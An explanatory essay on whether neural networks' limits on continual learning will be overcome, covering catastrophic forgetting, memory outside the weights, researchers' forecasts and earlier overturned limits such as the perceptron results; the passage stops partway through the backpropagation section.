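# Whether limits on continual learning in neural networks are likely to be overcome

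## What continual learning is and where neural networks fall short

Continual learning is the ability of a system to improve from a sequence of experiences while keeping the useful knowledge and skill it already has. People do this all their lives, but artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, do it badly. Researchers have known this since the late 1980s and still disagree about the cause. Some blame the way engineers train and deploy networks, which could change, while others suspect constraints that no change of method would remove.

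Andrew Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that if a user explains something to a language model in one conversation, the model will have no trace of it in the next unless the software around it saved notes. This is because developers freeze a model's weights (the numbers in the network that training adjusts and that store what it has learned) before they release it. One reason for freezing them, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account of the field, is that if every chat changed the weights, malicious users could corrupt a model on purpose and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training by accident.

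### Why the order of training matters

A network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the multipliers. To train it, engineers define a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The training program calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. It repeats this many times.

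Nearly every weight affects nearly every answer, so a training step that improves one answer can make another worse. Engineers get around this by shuffling the examples so that each batch is a random draw from the whole collection. On average, a step computed from such a batch goes in the same direction as a step computed from the whole collection, and old examples keep reappearing, so training can correct any answers that got worse. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or IID.

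A sequence of tasks breaks that condition. While the network trains on its fifth task, the loss includes only that task's term, L₅, so training does not penalize changes that ruin performance on the first four. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes the classical problem as keeping the total loss on all tasks so far low when tasks arrive one at a time and the data from earlier tasks is wholly or mostly unavailable. For five tasks, that total is L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅.

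In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the first clear report of how badly a neural network can forget what it has learned when it is trained on something new. Robert French describes their experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999). McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" sums alone and kept testing it on the ones. Within five rounds, its accuracy on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth.

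People also forget old material when they learn new material, but more gradually than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, and gradually lost the old pairs. McCloskey and Cohen put a network through a version of that experiment, and it lost the old pairs abruptly, although it could learn both lists when trained on them together. Earlier researchers had known that new learning disturbs old learning in networks, but McCloskey and Cohen complained that these researchers sometimes wrote as if the effect were mild or easy to avoid. The abrupt form became known as catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting, meaning a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones.

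French traces this forgetting to the shared weights, which are also the source of what networks do well. If each sum had its own weights, learning a new one would not disturb the others. But the network would then be a lookup table, and practice on 7+2 would not help with 8+2.

A model with two weights can show how learning a new task can damage an old one. Suppose the model outputs w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and starts at w = (1,1). In task A, the correct output for the input (1,1) is 2, which the model already gives. In task B, the correct output for the input (1,0) is 0, but the model gives 1. Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0 and w₂ therefore has no effect on the output. With weights of (0,1), the model now gets B right but outputs 1 instead of 2 on A.

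The weights (0,2) would have fitted both tasks. Every pair with w₁ = 0 fits B equally well, so only the example from A could have separated (0,1) from (0,2). The order of training caused the failure, since alternating between the tasks fixes it. If the trainer repeatedly fits A exactly and then B exactly, the weights go from (0,1) to (0.5,1.5), then (0,1.5), then (0.25,1.75), then (0,1.75), and the error left on A halves with every round.

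Suppose we now add task C, where the correct output for the input (0,1) is 3. B needs w₁ = 0 and C needs w₂ = 3, but with those weights the output for A is 3 instead of 2. No weights fit all three tasks, so shuffling won't help. The weights that minimise the sum of squared errors are (−1/3, 8/3), which miss every target by a third. This is a failure of capacity, a kind of limit we can prove theorems about, but it is specific to this model. If we add a third weight that multiplies x₁·x₂, the weights (0, 3, −1) fit A, B and C exactly.

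Both failures show up as a lower score on an old task. One way to tell them apart is to train the same network on all the tasks together. If it succeeds, as McCloskey and Cohen's network did with the word lists, it had enough capacity, and the forgetting was a training artefact. A training artefact is a failure that disappears with a change to the data order, objective, optimiser, scale or architecture. A lasting constraint is a limit that remains under every practical change of method. The definition includes "practical" because a capacity failure that a slightly larger model would fix is not a great obstacle, while one that would require a new model for every month of experience might be.

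### Forgetting, lost plasticity and weak accumulation

Forgetting is the oldest of three complaints about neural networks that learn tasks in sequence. A network can also suffer loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn new tasks after long training on earlier ones. Engineers therefore face a stability-plasticity trade-off between protecting old knowledge and absorbing new knowledge. Freezing a network's weights, for example, prevents all forgetting but also stops the network from learning anything new.

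The remaining shortfall is weak accumulation. A learner might forget nothing and stay fully able to learn, yet still approach its thousandth task as if it were its first. Lampinen contrasts this with a mathematician, who after learning hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better because of it. Such help between tasks is called forward transfer when it aids later learning and backward transfer when it improves earlier skills.

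Researchers put numbers on this by testing a learner on every task after every stage of training. Write R(i,j) for its accuracy on task j after stage i, with R(0,j) for the untrained starting point. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods for updating language models, uses two standard averages over a sequence of K tasks:

- Backward transfer is the average of R(K,k) − R(k,k) over all tasks but the last: accuracy at the end minus accuracy just after learning the task. A negative value means forgetting.
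- Forward transfer is the average of R(k−1,k) − R(0,k) over all tasks but the first: accuracy just before training on a task, minus accuracy at the very start.

Suppose the two-weight model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one on tasks A and B. Its backward transfer is 0 − 1 = −1, and its forward transfer is 0 − 0 = 0, since practice on A did not help with B. Neither average detects loss of plasticity. Detecting it requires comparing R(k,k), the score on a task right after learning it, with the score of a fresh network after the same training.

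Sources disagree about which shortfall matters most today. Transformer reports that catastrophic forgetting is as inevitable in large language models as it was in the toy networks. Lampinen thinks the field spent too long on forgetting. Developers already train language models in stages on very different material (general text, then worked examples, then trial and error with rewards), and he argues that this could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. He thinks scale and broad initial training have greatly reduced both forgetting and loss of plasticity, and that the worst remaining gap is in accumulation. His argument is good, but it covers only a handful of stages that engineers planned and checked. A model that learned from its daily work would go through thousands of small updates with nobody choosing the data.

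A good learner should also overwrite a fact when it changes, without changing related facts, so perfect retention is not the goal. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes a test of this built from monthly copies of Wikipedia, and calls the failure to discard an outdated fact "catastrophic memorizing".

### Where learning can be kept

So far the discussion has assumed that learning means changing weights. Hou and colleagues point out that this was a design choice of the early field and no part of the goal itself. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools), offers a single equation for the wider view:

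(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system has saved outside them, e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. In a model with frozen weights, θ′ = θ, so all the learning has to go into s.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by where learning is stored and how long it lasts. Learning lasts the shortest time in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. A user can put instructions or worked examples there and the model will adapt its answers to them, which researchers call in-context learning. The adaptation is lost when the session ends.

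Notes stored outside the model last longer. The harness, meaning the software around a model that supplies tools, notes and memory, can save a file at the end of one session and load it at the start of the next. In *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), the system stores a few labelled examples of each new category and supplies the growing collection as context whenever it classifies something, without changing any weights. One can also check, correct or delete a single record, an advantage described in *Panini* (2026), which proposes a structured memory of this kind. Weights offer no built-in way to trace a fact to its source or remove it. They also have limited capacity, which an estimate quoted in *Panini* puts at roughly two bits per weight, or about two gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights. But notes affect the model only when they are in its context window,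 which has limited space.

Information stored in a model's weights lasts the longest and affects every answer without having to be looked up. Changing the weights after release is still mostly a research topic. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that methods for doing this bring back the classical problems of forgetting and instability, and it lists lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems.

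A model can forget even when its weights don't change. GEPA, one method in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, leaves the weights alone and rewrites the model's instructions, which different tasks also share. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but accuracy on those questions fell nearly all the way back after GEPA went on to rewrite the instructions for biology.

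Sources disagree about whether note-taking counts as learning. Transformer says it does not, and compares current models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as continual learning. If the term means improving from experience while keeping what was already learned, then notes count whenever they produce that improvement. How much improvement they can produce has to be tested by experiment.

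### What "overcome" could mean

People who ask whether these limits will be overcome may have quite different things in mind.

The most modest goal is a method that works in the laboratory and needs about the same amount of training for each new task, however many came before. Without that limit, the problem already has a solution: save all the data and retrain from scratch on everything whenever a task arrives. For n tasks of equal size, that takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 units of training, so a hundred tasks take 5,050 units instead of 100. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applies a similar limit, giving eight methods an equal budget per stage on one small language model. On a chain of three unrelated tasks, only one method finished with every score at or above its starting level, and methods of the same family then struggled to replace outdated facts.

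In a more commercial sense, continual learning means that a deployed model improves on the job, by any method. *Continual Learning Exam* tests for this with 120 tasks written by professionals. Each task is a series of five assignments in one line of work. Later assignments build on experience from earlier ones, and an agent must pass each to reach the next. The weights stay frozen, but the agents keep their notes. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments, even with feedback and a second attempt after a first failure, and it completed all five assignments in 23.3% of tasks. However, these scores reflect existing ability as well as learning. An agent that fails the first assignment because it is hard also loses the other four, and an agent that passes all five may have done so without learning anything.

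The most demanding meaning of continual learning is learning as efficiently and lastingly as a person does. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that he thinks this would take a system that gathers its own training data from arbitrary new experience, works out what problem it faces, and learns new things without overwriting old ones. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* gives more testable criteria for whether a system has absorbed a new fact. The system should combine the fact with what it already knew, revise beliefs that the fact makes outdated, bring it up unprompted when it is relevant, and recognise what it still does not know. Matching people would not require perfect retention, since people forget a good deal, though mostly gradually.

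The answer may differ for each of these. A company could sell a model that gets better at its work through notes alone, while training weights in sequence remains unsolved. A method could work in the laboratory but not be deployed because, as Lampinen observes, updating weights often, or differently for each user, is expensive and technically awkward. Both could arrive well before any system masters an unfamiliar field from as little experience as a person needs. A forecast that continual learning will be "solved" by some date is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of the three it means.

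## The main forecasts and the reasons behind them

Most people who forecast the future of continual learning don't say which of these three meanings they have in mind. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is clearer because he ties his forecast to video editing, a job he pays people to do. His editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Patel (2025) wrote in June that he would take a 50/50 bet on 2032 as the date when an AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. An AI editor would then understand his channel after six months as well as a human editor would.

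In February 2026 Patel put the same case to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that this would take one to three years, which means early 2029 at the latest. He was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten years.

For the same test, the dates by which these forecasters see a 50% chance of success are only a few years apart. They disagree much more about what has to happen first. Amodei thinks today's kind of model may be nearly enough. Others expect developers to start updating models' weights after release, using methods close to current ones. Patel and several prominent researchers think the field still lacks something important. Some limits may also never go away, though few people defend that view.

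### Fixed weights with long contexts and notes will be enough

Amodei concedes that models learn less from each example than people do, since training uses trillions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), far more text than any person sees. He guesses that this doesn't matter. A network starts with random weights, while a baby's brain already has structure from evolution, so he thinks training replaces part of evolution as well as part of a lifetime's learning. In-context learning then substitutes for learning on the job. He calls it a little weaker and shorter-term than human learning, but points out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He says training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he doesn't know for sure. He is more confident that they are enough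 to earn AI companies trillions of dollars.

Amodei's best evidence comes from programming. A new programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, yet Amodei says that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code itself serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this supports his point, because if a model gets everything it needs by reading the code into its context, context has replaced six months of learning.

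That is a good reply for programming, but it works only where the knowledge already exists in writing. Nobody has written down most of what Patel's editors know about his taste. Amodei thinks an AI could learn it by studying past edits, reading what the audience posts and asking Patel and his staff questions.

The context would also have to get much longer. At a million tokens a week, six months of work comes to 26 million tokens, while the longest context windows in January 2026 held one to two million, according to Transformer. Patel said that windows grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range. He also said that people found models got worse at using very long contexts. Amodei blames this on developers who train a model on short contexts and then let customers use long ones. He also sees a difficulty in storing the data that a model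 keeps in memory for every token it has read. He considers both to be engineering problems rather than research problems.

Amodei separately forecast that "a single model learning on the job" had a good chance of arriving within a year or two. The only method he described was longer context. He may therefore count as a solution what Patel would call a workaround, which could explain part of the gap between their dates.

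The same month, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he doubts continual learning is necessary. He also suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe, since a model with fixed weights is the same model in every conversation. He thought an international agreement not to build systems that learn continually was unlikely, but not "dead on arrival". A company with a working method could therefore choose not to release it.

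Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more dismissive. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that the ability Patel describes doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. *Transformer* quotes him calling it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle researchers can't resist. In his view, developers who simply keep scaling their systems will get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks this will produce a new type of AI.

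In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball described the kind of experience that persuades people of this view. When he started a complex project with Claude Opus 4.6, the model would look through his older projects for similar ones. It might find that a dataset had once caused trouble with a certain tool, and plan for that this time. A human engineer picks up this kind of knowledge over weeks or months. The same month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that context and skills (saved files of instructions) would mostly solve the problem, and that this would be clear within the year.

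*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the milder forecast that notes and long contexts should become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". It also describes how notes can do harm. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept bringing up a saved note in conversations where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored the note.

All these people use "overcome" in the commercial sense, and Amodei and Lambert sometimes make a weaker claim, that AI can change the economy without learning on the job. Their argument assumes that the useful part of experience can fit into text (or whatever else a context can hold) and that models can make good use of very large amounts of it. The argument would be in doubt if agents with good notes improved for the first few weeks of a job and then stalled while human colleagues kept getting better.

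### Methods for updating weights will soon be good enough

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would probably get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that some people online wondered whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers didn't. Douglas did not specify a method or a test. If he would count better notes as a solution, his forecast belongs with Amodei's. Without a test, the prediction will be hard to judge at the end of 2026 unless a lab releases something that nearly everyone accepts as a solution.

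An essay from early 2026, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, gives a clearer reason to expect weight updating soon. It notes that language models already have two kinds of memory that surpass ours. Their weights hold enough knowledge for them to score above 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions where experts score about 70%. A context window of 128,000 tokens holds a 300-page book, and a model can often learn a new notation or writing style from a few examples placed there. But nothing transfers what a model learns in its context window to its weights. The "overhang" is the ability that models would gain if someone connected the two.

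One way to connect them is to train a model to give the same answers without its notes as it gives with them. Another is to build a network in which some weights keep changing during use, as Google researchers did with two designs called Titans and Hope. The essay describes these as promising and suggests that several labs are working on something similar. It adds that nobody knows whether they will scale. The largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, who led the work on Hope, how far it had brought the field, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

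The essay argues that updating a model's weights is worthwhile even if notes work, because in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, while training can form new ones. This is plausible, but it is one of the main questions experiments would have to settle.

A commenter on the essay thinks the main obstacle is a lack of suitable training data. Developers teach models to handle long contexts using books, PDFs and snippets joined together, which seldom show anyone trying something, failing, getting feedback and doing better. The commenter suspects that Titans might already be capable of a crude form of continual learning, and that nobody would know because nobody has trained it on records of learning. If so, a rich company could fix the problem by collecting better data.

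Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related argument in a reply to Patel. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning is similar, in that the model tries a task, receives a reward or a penalty, and is trained to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Greenblatt says AI systems are worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. He regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. For Patel's podcast chores, he thinks ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and that nobody has turned this into an easy product.

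Greenblatt expects AI to reach full human learning efficiency late. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon do 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If a network could learn as much per operation as a brain, a run of that size would almost immediately produce a vastly superhuman AI. He expects that AI, by using far more data and sharing what it learns across copies, will automate AI research before it matches the best human learners.

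In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a 50% chance of human-like on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expects AI programmers to speed up AI research so much that advances that seem to belong in 2032 arrive years sooner. His scenario starts with crude versions, in which a company fine-tunes its model on recent work every week, and later every day.

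Weight updating may reach companies before it reaches the public. The overhang essay expects early uses where a developer can compute an update once and share it among many users. It also suggests that firms might pay for a private model that keeps training on their code, documents and internal messages. A senior engineer costs over $200,000 a year, so even an expensive service could pay for itself. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* introduces Engram, a start-up with this plan. Its founders want a model to know a company as well as an employee who has worked there for several years, though they have reason to sound confident when talking to a venture-capital firm.

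Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has had markets on this. The most precise is *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. For the market to resolve YES, a top-ten model must have a public version before 1 January 2028 that automatically updates its own weights during or after users' sessions, with changes that build up over time. Saved notes and weekly fine-tuning don't count, so the early stages of Kokotajlo's scenario wouldn't qualify. In May 2026 the market put the probability of a YES at 57%.

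That figure came from only 12 traders, one of whom offered to bet 10,000 units of play money on NO at 50%. A sister market, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, stood at 25% in March 2026 with three traders. Its rules gave the 2028 deadline instead of the 2027 one in its title, so it is unclear which date they were betting on.

An older Manifold market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, instead requires a conceptual advance that makes language models better at learning from context, and excludes gains from scaling alone. It stood at 40% in October 2025, also with 12 traders. With so few people betting, these prices show little more than that a few interested amateurs were unsure.

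People who expect that commercial models will soon update their weights in daily use assume that laboratory methods that work on small models, or over a few planned training stages, will also work there. A method that kept old skills through ten updates but lost them by the thousandth, or that worked on small models but failed on large ones, would be evidence against this assumption.

### Human-like learning needs new ideas

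Patel says he has spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast. He found language models mediocre at jobs that ought to suit them, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and he could not get them to improve permanently. If he rewrote a few bad paragraphs, the model's next suggestions in that session were better, but the improvement was lost by the next one.

Patel doubts that summaries can make up for the lack of continual learning. Claude Code summarizes its own history when its context fills up, and Patel found that it would then often undo an improvement they had made together because the summary left out the reason for it. He compares learning from notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners, each of whom gets one attempt and leaves instructions for the next, and none of whom would ever play well. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August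 2026), he used the same comparison and still held that AI can't do whole jobs with only notes to connect its sessions.

Patel's comparison is a little unfair, because his students have never played a note, while a language model starts each session with enormous general skill. The model is more like a professional saxophonist who reads a predecessor's notes before joining a band, which could work quite well. But the professional would also improve over a season in ways that nobody could put in the notes, and Patel's argument depends on that improvement.

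In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) adds an argument based on what AI companies pay for, which includes large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. He argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He considers the objection that it is cheaper to teach a common skill once and copy it. He accepts this for browsers, but argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a training process for one lab's way of preparing slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

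Amodei responds to the point about spending by saying that Anthropic wants these environments to be varied enough for the model to generalise to new skills, and isn't trying to cover every skill. He compares this to language models, which began to generalise when developers trained them on the whole web instead of narrow collections of text. Both men can explain the spending, so it is weak evidence for either view. The macrophage story is harder to answer, because the biologist's problem remains until models can learn such tasks from a brief explanation.

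In the same December essay, Patel wrote that human-level continual learning "may take another 5 to 10 years", which is consistent with his earlier bet on 2032. He also disputes Kokotajlo's view that automated research offers a shortcut. People have looked for a human-like learning algorithm for most of a century, and he finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would be the one to discover it. His argument counts against assuming that automated research will solve the problem, but it isn't decisive, because programs have often helped people find things that the programs could not use themselves.

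Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the bottleneck. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, adding memory would not fix the underlying problem, because a model that draws narrow lessons from experience would still do so when it could store more of them.

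Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding members, gave the best-known long estimate in October 2025, when he told Patel that it would take about a decade to fix the failings of AI agents. Those failings included weak computer use and poor handling of images and sound as well as the lack of continual learning, so continual learning could be solved sooner. According to Transformer, he has also said that he expects a major change in the algorithms behind language models, and that the field is "three or four or five" big papers from solving continual learning.

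Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from human text. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation, and so will always need updating. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, but he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas that he and his colleagues have already developed.

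Bing Liu, the textbook author, is similarly unworried about forgetting itself. In a talk abstract posted on the blog *HYBRID DIALECTIC*, he reports that continual learning can reach its theoretical upper bound of accuracy, where earlier methods often fell well short. He told Transformer that Hope was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". His doubts are about the work around the training step. He said people still have to feed such systems neatly packaged data and work out which parts should update when, and that when several learning systems run at once, it gets hard to tell which of them made a mistake.

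Some of this disagreement arises because people have different machines in mind. Shibhansh Dohare, who studies continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that people who post about AI online mostly mean language models, while many academics mean all AI systems, including robots. A robot encounters far more variety than a program that handles only text, and most of what it encounters has never been written down.

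Andrew Lampinen stands between this group and the optimists. He sees weak accumulation as the main remaining gap, and in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026) he describes two ways to close it. The first is a system that writes notes, looks them up when needed and later trains on them, which may be enough. The second is to update the model frequently, which is expensive now but should get cheaper as smaller models reach the same level of performance.

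Alternatively, something more basic may have to change. Engineers have sharply separated what a model learns in context from what it learns in training. Brains have no such separation, because connections between neurons change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. Lampinen doesn't choose between these two possibilities or give a date for overcoming the limits. He adds that AI may not need continual learning to reach any particular goal, since language models already seem to have produced new mathematical insights without it.

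Everyone in this group except Lampinen uses "overcome" in its most demanding sense, learning as a person does, and that alone explains some of their later dates. Their case depends on AI and human learning differing in kind, so that more data, longer contexts and faster updates won't close the gap. An AI editor that used only familiar methods and matched Patel's human editors after six months would refute their case, and Patel deserves credit for proposing a test that could prove him wrong.

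### Some limits will last

Few prominent researchers say outright that continual learning in neural networks faces permanent limits. Even the pessimists mostly say that overcoming the limits will take longer or need a different design. But someone could build a case for permanent limits from premises that are fairly common.

One argument that the limits will persist is that when tasks share weights, the trainer has to keep rehearsing old skills. If the trainer puts as much effort into rehearsal at each stage as into the new task, each old task gets a tenth of that effort after ten tasks and a thousandth after a thousand. If the trainer rehearses more to make up for this, each new task takes more effort than the last. Separate weights for each task would avoid this problem but rule out any transfer between tasks.

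Memory is also finite. The estimate of two gigabytes for a model with eight billion weights is 16 billion bits. If the model took in a million words a day through its work, each carrying ten bits of new information, and kept everything, it would be full in 1,600 days, even starting empty. If ten thousand copies sent their experience to the same weights, it would be full in about four hours. Sutton and Javed's claim that the world is far bigger than any agent also implies that a learner of fixed size can never keep everything.

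The last premise concerns cost. Companies can serve models cheaply because many users share the same weights, so a chip can load them once for a whole batch of requests. Giving each user their own weights would prevent this sharing. A separate copy of that eight-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, would also take 16 gigabytes per user. Developers can instead keep the main model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights for each person, which Transformer says takes about as much memory as one short phone video. But it also reports that these add-ons can't handle large changes in skill.

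Shared weights and finite memory don't by themselves put human-level learning out of reach. Brains also have a limited number of connections and use them for many things at once, yet people learn all their lives. These limits do rule out a fixed-size network that keeps everything, but nobody needs one. Cost is a more serious obstacle for a business, but it depends on hardware and methods that keep changing.

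This view is strongest only when "overcome" has its laboratory meaning and "keeping old skills" means keeping all of them forever, with no growth in the model or in the effort per task. A method that learned thousands of varied tasks with constant effort per task, and forgot only as mildly as people do, would refute nearly all of it.

### Where the positions part

Forgetting, the oldest complaint about neural networks, turns out not to be what divides most of these people. Sutton calls it curable, Liu says it is possible to reach the upper bound, and Lampinen, unlike Transformer, thinks scale has already shrunk the problem. The real disagreements are about other things:

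- Can people or models write down most of what experience teaches? Amodei's case needs this to be true well beyond programming. Patel thinks too much gets lost, and his editors are a fair test because so much of their skill is taste.
- Does in-context learning stretch from days to months? Amodei sees only engineering in the way. If models with much longer windows still make poor use of early material, he is wrong about that, and weight updating becomes more important.
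- Will updates that work in a few planned stages still work after thousands of unplanned ones? Those who expect weight updating soon have to assume so. Liu's doubts about who selects the data apply here, even if forgetting is curable.
- Is the human advantage one of degree? Greenblatt thinks AI systems can close it by judging their own work better and learning more from each attempt. Sutskever's remark about generalisation suggests a deeper fault. A steady fall in the number of examples that models need for an unfamiliar task would favour Greenblatt.
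- Can AI systems that learn poorly help to invent ones that learn well? This accounts for much of the distance between Kokotajlo's 2028 and Patel's 2032.
- Will developers release a system that keeps changing? Per-user weights are expensive, and Amodei can imagine leaving continual learning out for safety's sake. A forecaster could be right about the science and still lose a bet on the product.

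## Past claims of fundamental limits that were overturned

Sutskever says that models generalise much worse than people. Many researchers before him also thought that neural networks lack something basic, and some of them had proofs. Four of their best-known claims have since been overturned, wholly or in part. A list of overturned claims can't show how often such claims are overturned, because it leaves out the ones that held, but it can show what has to change for that to happen. In three of the four cases, the critics' mathematics was correct but they drew the wrong conclusions from it.

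### Perceptrons and the missing learning rule

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple network that learned to recognise patterns, and perhaps a hundred groups went on to experiment with similar machines. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) called the results disappointing. The machines usually did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems got harder, and making them bigger or running them longer helped little. Minsky and Papert set out to prove what such machines could and could not compute.

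A perceptron in their sense has a set of detectors, each of which covers a limited part of a picture and produces a one or a zero. The machine multiplies each of these values by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold.

The simplest function this arrangement can't compute is exclusive-or (XOR), where the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so θ is at least 0. With one input on, the answer must be "yes", so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ is at least θ because θ isn't negative. The total with both inputs on therefore exceeds the threshold and the unit wrongly answers "yes". Training can't fix this because no weights satisfy all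 the conditions.

Minsky and Papert cared more about problems such as telling whether a drawing is all in one piece. They proved that a perceptron can't do this if each detector covers only a small region. Their proof uses a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a change at the right end, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces, so the correct answers follow the same pattern as XOR. If the perceptron's total for the original figure is 1 below the threshold for answering "connected", either change alone must raise the total by more than 1. Because no detector covers both ends, the two effects add, and making both changes raises the total by more than 2. The perceptron then answers "connected" for a figure in two pieces.

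Bigger detectors are a poor way around the limit. On a grid of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around, each detector would have to take in many hundreds of points. For some patterns, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points, and for some the learning time does too. Minsky and Papert concluded that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

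All of this concerned machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert knew that a network with enough hidden units (units between the input and the output) can represent any mapping. A simple rule always found the right weights for a single layer if they existed, but nobody had a good way to train several layers. On extending their results to several layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which they wanted further research to explain or overturn. In a 1971 report to funders, they wrote more bluntly that they believed a machine with a hidden layer "can do little more than can a low order perceptron", meaning one whose detectors each cover few points.

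Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, gave the answer most people remember. They first showed that a network can compute XOR with just one hidden unit. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit with weights of 1, and its threshold is 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. Both inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and the hidden unit connects to it with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on when one input is on, for a total of 1, and stays off when both are on, because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

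The harder part was getting a network to find such weights by itself. A unit with a sharp threshold is useless for gradient descent, since a tiny change to a weight usually changes nothing and occasionally flips the answer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used a smooth S-shaped curve instead, o = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the unit's total input and o is its output. They then worked backwards from the error. If t is the correct output, the error signals are:

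- for an output unit, δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o)
- for a hidden unit j, δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) · Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ, where wₖⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit k

Backpropagation assigns each hidden unit an error signal according to how strongly it feeds the units that were wrong. It then changes each weight in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit the weight leads to and the activity of the unit it comes from. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

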